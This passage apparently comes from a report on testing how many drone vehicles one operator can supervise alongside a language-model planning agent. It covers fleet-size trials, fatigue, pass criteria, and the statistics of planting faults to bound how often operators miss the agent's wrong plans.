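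They can then repeat the test with four, six, eight and ten vehicles. Operators should face the fleet sizes in different orders, since practice could make the largest fleet look easier to control than it is. Crandall and colleagues gave people three practice sessions first, because performance levelled off after that. As with the sprints in the Pentagon's challenge, success at each size should be required before moving to the next, since there is little reason to test ten vehicles in the field if the test with eight has already failed in the simulator.

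Test missions also have to be long enough for fatigue to show. On 16 November, the OFFSET commander's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 out of 100 in two hours, and a 20-minute test would have missed most of that rise.

Whether a fleet size passes should depend on its worst results as well as its average. The commander might require that operators notice a stalled vehicle within one minute in 95 percent of cases and never treat an undelivered order as delivered. A fleet size that breaks either limit fails, even if it produces more video. The testers should also run some missions with a simple menu of plays instead of the agent, because an agent that passes may still be no better than cheaper software.

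### How many planted faults are enough

Suppose that operators face 30 planted faults and catch them all. This looks convincing, but luck could explain it. If the true chance of missing a fault is p, the chance of catching 30 in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Operators who catch all 30 faults in a test could still have a true miss rate of almost 10 percent. At that rate, if the agent makes about one wrong plan per mission, they would approve a wrong plan roughly once every ten or eleven missions.

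| Planted faults, none missed | True miss rate may be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15 percent. The calculation also applies separately to each kind of fault at each fleet size. Thirty faults, five from each row of the earlier table, would provide very little evidence about lost links.

The testers also cannot plant the faults close together, because frequent faults would keep the operators unusually alert, as they may have done in the experiments on checking plans. If the real agent gets one plan in 20 wrong, a realistic test with 30 wrong plans needs 600 plans. At 20 plans per mission, that is 30 missions, or three each for ten operators.

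Spreading the faults over ten people can also hide one weak operator in the average. Suppose nine never miss a wrong plan and the tenth misses one in three. The tenth still has a 30 percent chance of catching all three and giving the group a perfect score. The base should therefore test each operator further before assigning them a full fleet, and keep planting an occasional fault in simulator training afterwards.

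A new version of the agent's language model may make different mistakes, so the base would have to repeat at least the tests that depend on the model. That could be expensive if the developer updates the model every few months. Keeping an older version that has passed may be cheaper.

If a test succeeds with eight vehicles per operator but fails with ten, the commander can still buy ten and keep two parked and fully charged as replacements. A parked vehicle needs almost no attention from the operator.
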